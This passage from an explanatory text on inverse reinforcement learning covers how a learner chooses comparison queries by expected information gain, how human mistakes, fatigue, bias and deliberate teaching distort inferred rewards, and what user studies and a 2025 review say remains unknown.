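People can also teach by demonstrating once and then choosing between pairs of trajectories. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) uses the demonstration to form a rough posterior over reward functions and the comparisons to refine it. A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information, so the learner has to choose the pairs well.

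An older rule picks the pair for which the learner is least sure what the person will say. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories is a perfect choice by this standard, although the answer would be meaningless. Their replacement scores a pair by

(the learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's expected uncertainty when answering).

This difference is the expected information gain. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero. In the six-cell grid, suppose grey is equally likely to be worth −5 or −10, and the learner asks the person to compare the short cut from Y with a walk through ten white cells. With β = 1, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 0.95 bits and the person's is 0.49 bits on average, so the score, calculated before rounding, is 0.47 bits. The question is useful because the person would usually have a clear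 preference if grey were worth −5.

In the first user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched the arm use each learned reward in a changed layout. They judged the system that used comparisons better at the task and said they would rather use it again.

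Participants did not find the comparison system significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. One reason was the wait of about 45 seconds for each comparison, or more than 11 minutes in total. The study didn't match the two systems on time or number of answers, so it doesn't show that comparisons teach more per minute. It also used the older rule to pick the pairs, and one participant complained that it was hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

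Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two rules for choosing pairs, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they could more often tell the options apart. They also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those answers. The researchers had prepared 500,000 possible questions in advance to shorten the wait.

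Bıyık and colleagues also show how to include the person's effort in the decision to stop. The designer gives each question a penalty in the same units as the information gain, and the learner stops when every question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. If the penalty for a 45-second wait were 0.2 bits, the question about the short cut would be worth asking, but one expected to give 0.1 bits would not. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. They tested the rule only with simulated users, and their penalty measured how easy a question was to interpret, not how long it took.

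One piece of advice can cover many states. "Keep right unless you are overtaking" applies to thousands of traffic situations, but it gives little information about how much delay a driver would accept to follow it. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan have the learner ask for advice as the need arises, so the person doesn't have to anticipate every situation. They hypothesize that this reduces the burden on the person. The states still have to be similar enough for one piece of advice to fit them all, an objection Pan and colleagues raised to later work by Odom and Natarajan.

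### What one mistake does to the reward

Suppose grey in the six-cell grid is worth −5, but the person mistakenly steps left from Y, onto the shortcut. The learner again starts with three equally likely values.

| Grey is worth | Posterior after the mistake, β = 1 | Posterior after the mistake, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| −3.5 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| −5 (true) | 0.10 | less than 0.0001 |

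If the person answers correctly from then on, −5 becomes the most likely value after four answers for the learner with β = 1 and after 95 for the learner with β = 5. Both would plan the right route after one correct answer, because their most likely value is then −3.5, which also favours the long way round. A mistake can therefore distort the reward long after the learner's behaviour looks right, and the error would show up only when the layout changed.

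Cui and Niekum gave ARC wrong labels for 10%, 20% or 40% of steps. When 40% were wrong, lowering the learner's confidence in the labels improved its policy. This matches Bajgar and colleagues' finding that underestimating the expert's reliability is usually safer than overestimating it. However, lower confidence slows learning from a person who rarely makes mistakes.

Tiredness makes a single value of β unsuitable. If someone answers carefully at first and carelessly after an hour, their β falls during the session, so a learner with a fixed value will give either too little weight to the early answers or too much to the later ones. Cui and Niekum suggest adjusting the confidence in each answer according to how well it agrees with the others. The learner could also repeat a few early questions late in the session to check whether the person's answers have become less consistent, though this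 would lengthen the session.

These corrections work for random slips, but some errors are consistently in one direction. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A learner that watches them drive will infer a reward for bolder driving than they want, and further demonstrations will make it more certain of that reward. Comparisons could reveal the difference, because people can judge the car's driving as passengers. Bıyık and colleagues' method gives demonstrations their own value of β, so a designer who suspects a bias can give them less weight than the comparisons.

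The learner can also mistake a person's clumsy control for a preference. In simulations with the robot arm, starting with three demonstrations led to slower learning than starting with one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the demonstrations, which made the learner more confident in the wrong reward. HI-IRL collects extra demonstrations of the legs the learner fails, so if people also find those legs difficult, it will collect more data where human demonstrations are worst.

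### When the person is performing for the learner

People also change their demonstrations on purpose when teaching. In two experiments by Ho and colleagues, these changes matched the predictions of a model of deliberate teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later described how a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration can carry meaning when the demonstrator and the observer both understand that the action is a demonstration.

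Ordinary IRL takes demonstrations literally. Suppose grey is worth −2, so that the short cut is best, but a teacher takes the long way round to show that grey cells are bad. The learner will conclude that grey is worth at most −3, avoid the short cut, and lose 1 each time it starts from Y. It has learned that grey is worse than white, as the teacher intended, but it overestimates the difference. A pause made for emphasis beside the grey cell could also mislead the learner if the software records it as a decision to stay.

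In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the extra clarity outweighed any such distortion, even for standard IRL. BIO-IRL explicitly accounts for teaching, but it assumes the teacher chooses ideal demonstrations, which 35 of Cakmak and Lopes's 40 unaided participants did not do. It would therefore treat their poor choices as meaningful. When the learner picks the starting state, only the route from there can reveal the teacher's intentions.

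### The field's own list of missing evidence

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) set out what researchers in this area think they still need to find out. The article grew out of three workshops and covers robots that learn while interacting with people, whether or not they learn a reward. One recommendation is to "treat humans as humans, not oracles", where an oracle is a source that always gives the right answer. They note that people vary their teaching, get tired or frustrated, and adapt to the robot as it improves.

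Baraka and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard measures or benchmarks. Some researchers test with programs that give perfect feedback and others with programs that make random errors. Studies with people may use experts or novices, in a laboratory or online. These differences make it hard to compare the savings reported in different studies. They also want better simulated teachers, since adding random errors to a perfect expert does not capture how people behave.

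Their call for long-term studies applies especially to targeted teaching. Cakmak and Lopes's participants taught a single task, and a few sentences of advice more than tripled the number who taught it optimally. People who used a system every week might learn to choose good demonstrations without being asked, which would reduce the advantage of a learner that chooses for them. They might also get faster at answering the learner's questions. A single session can't show which effect would be larger.
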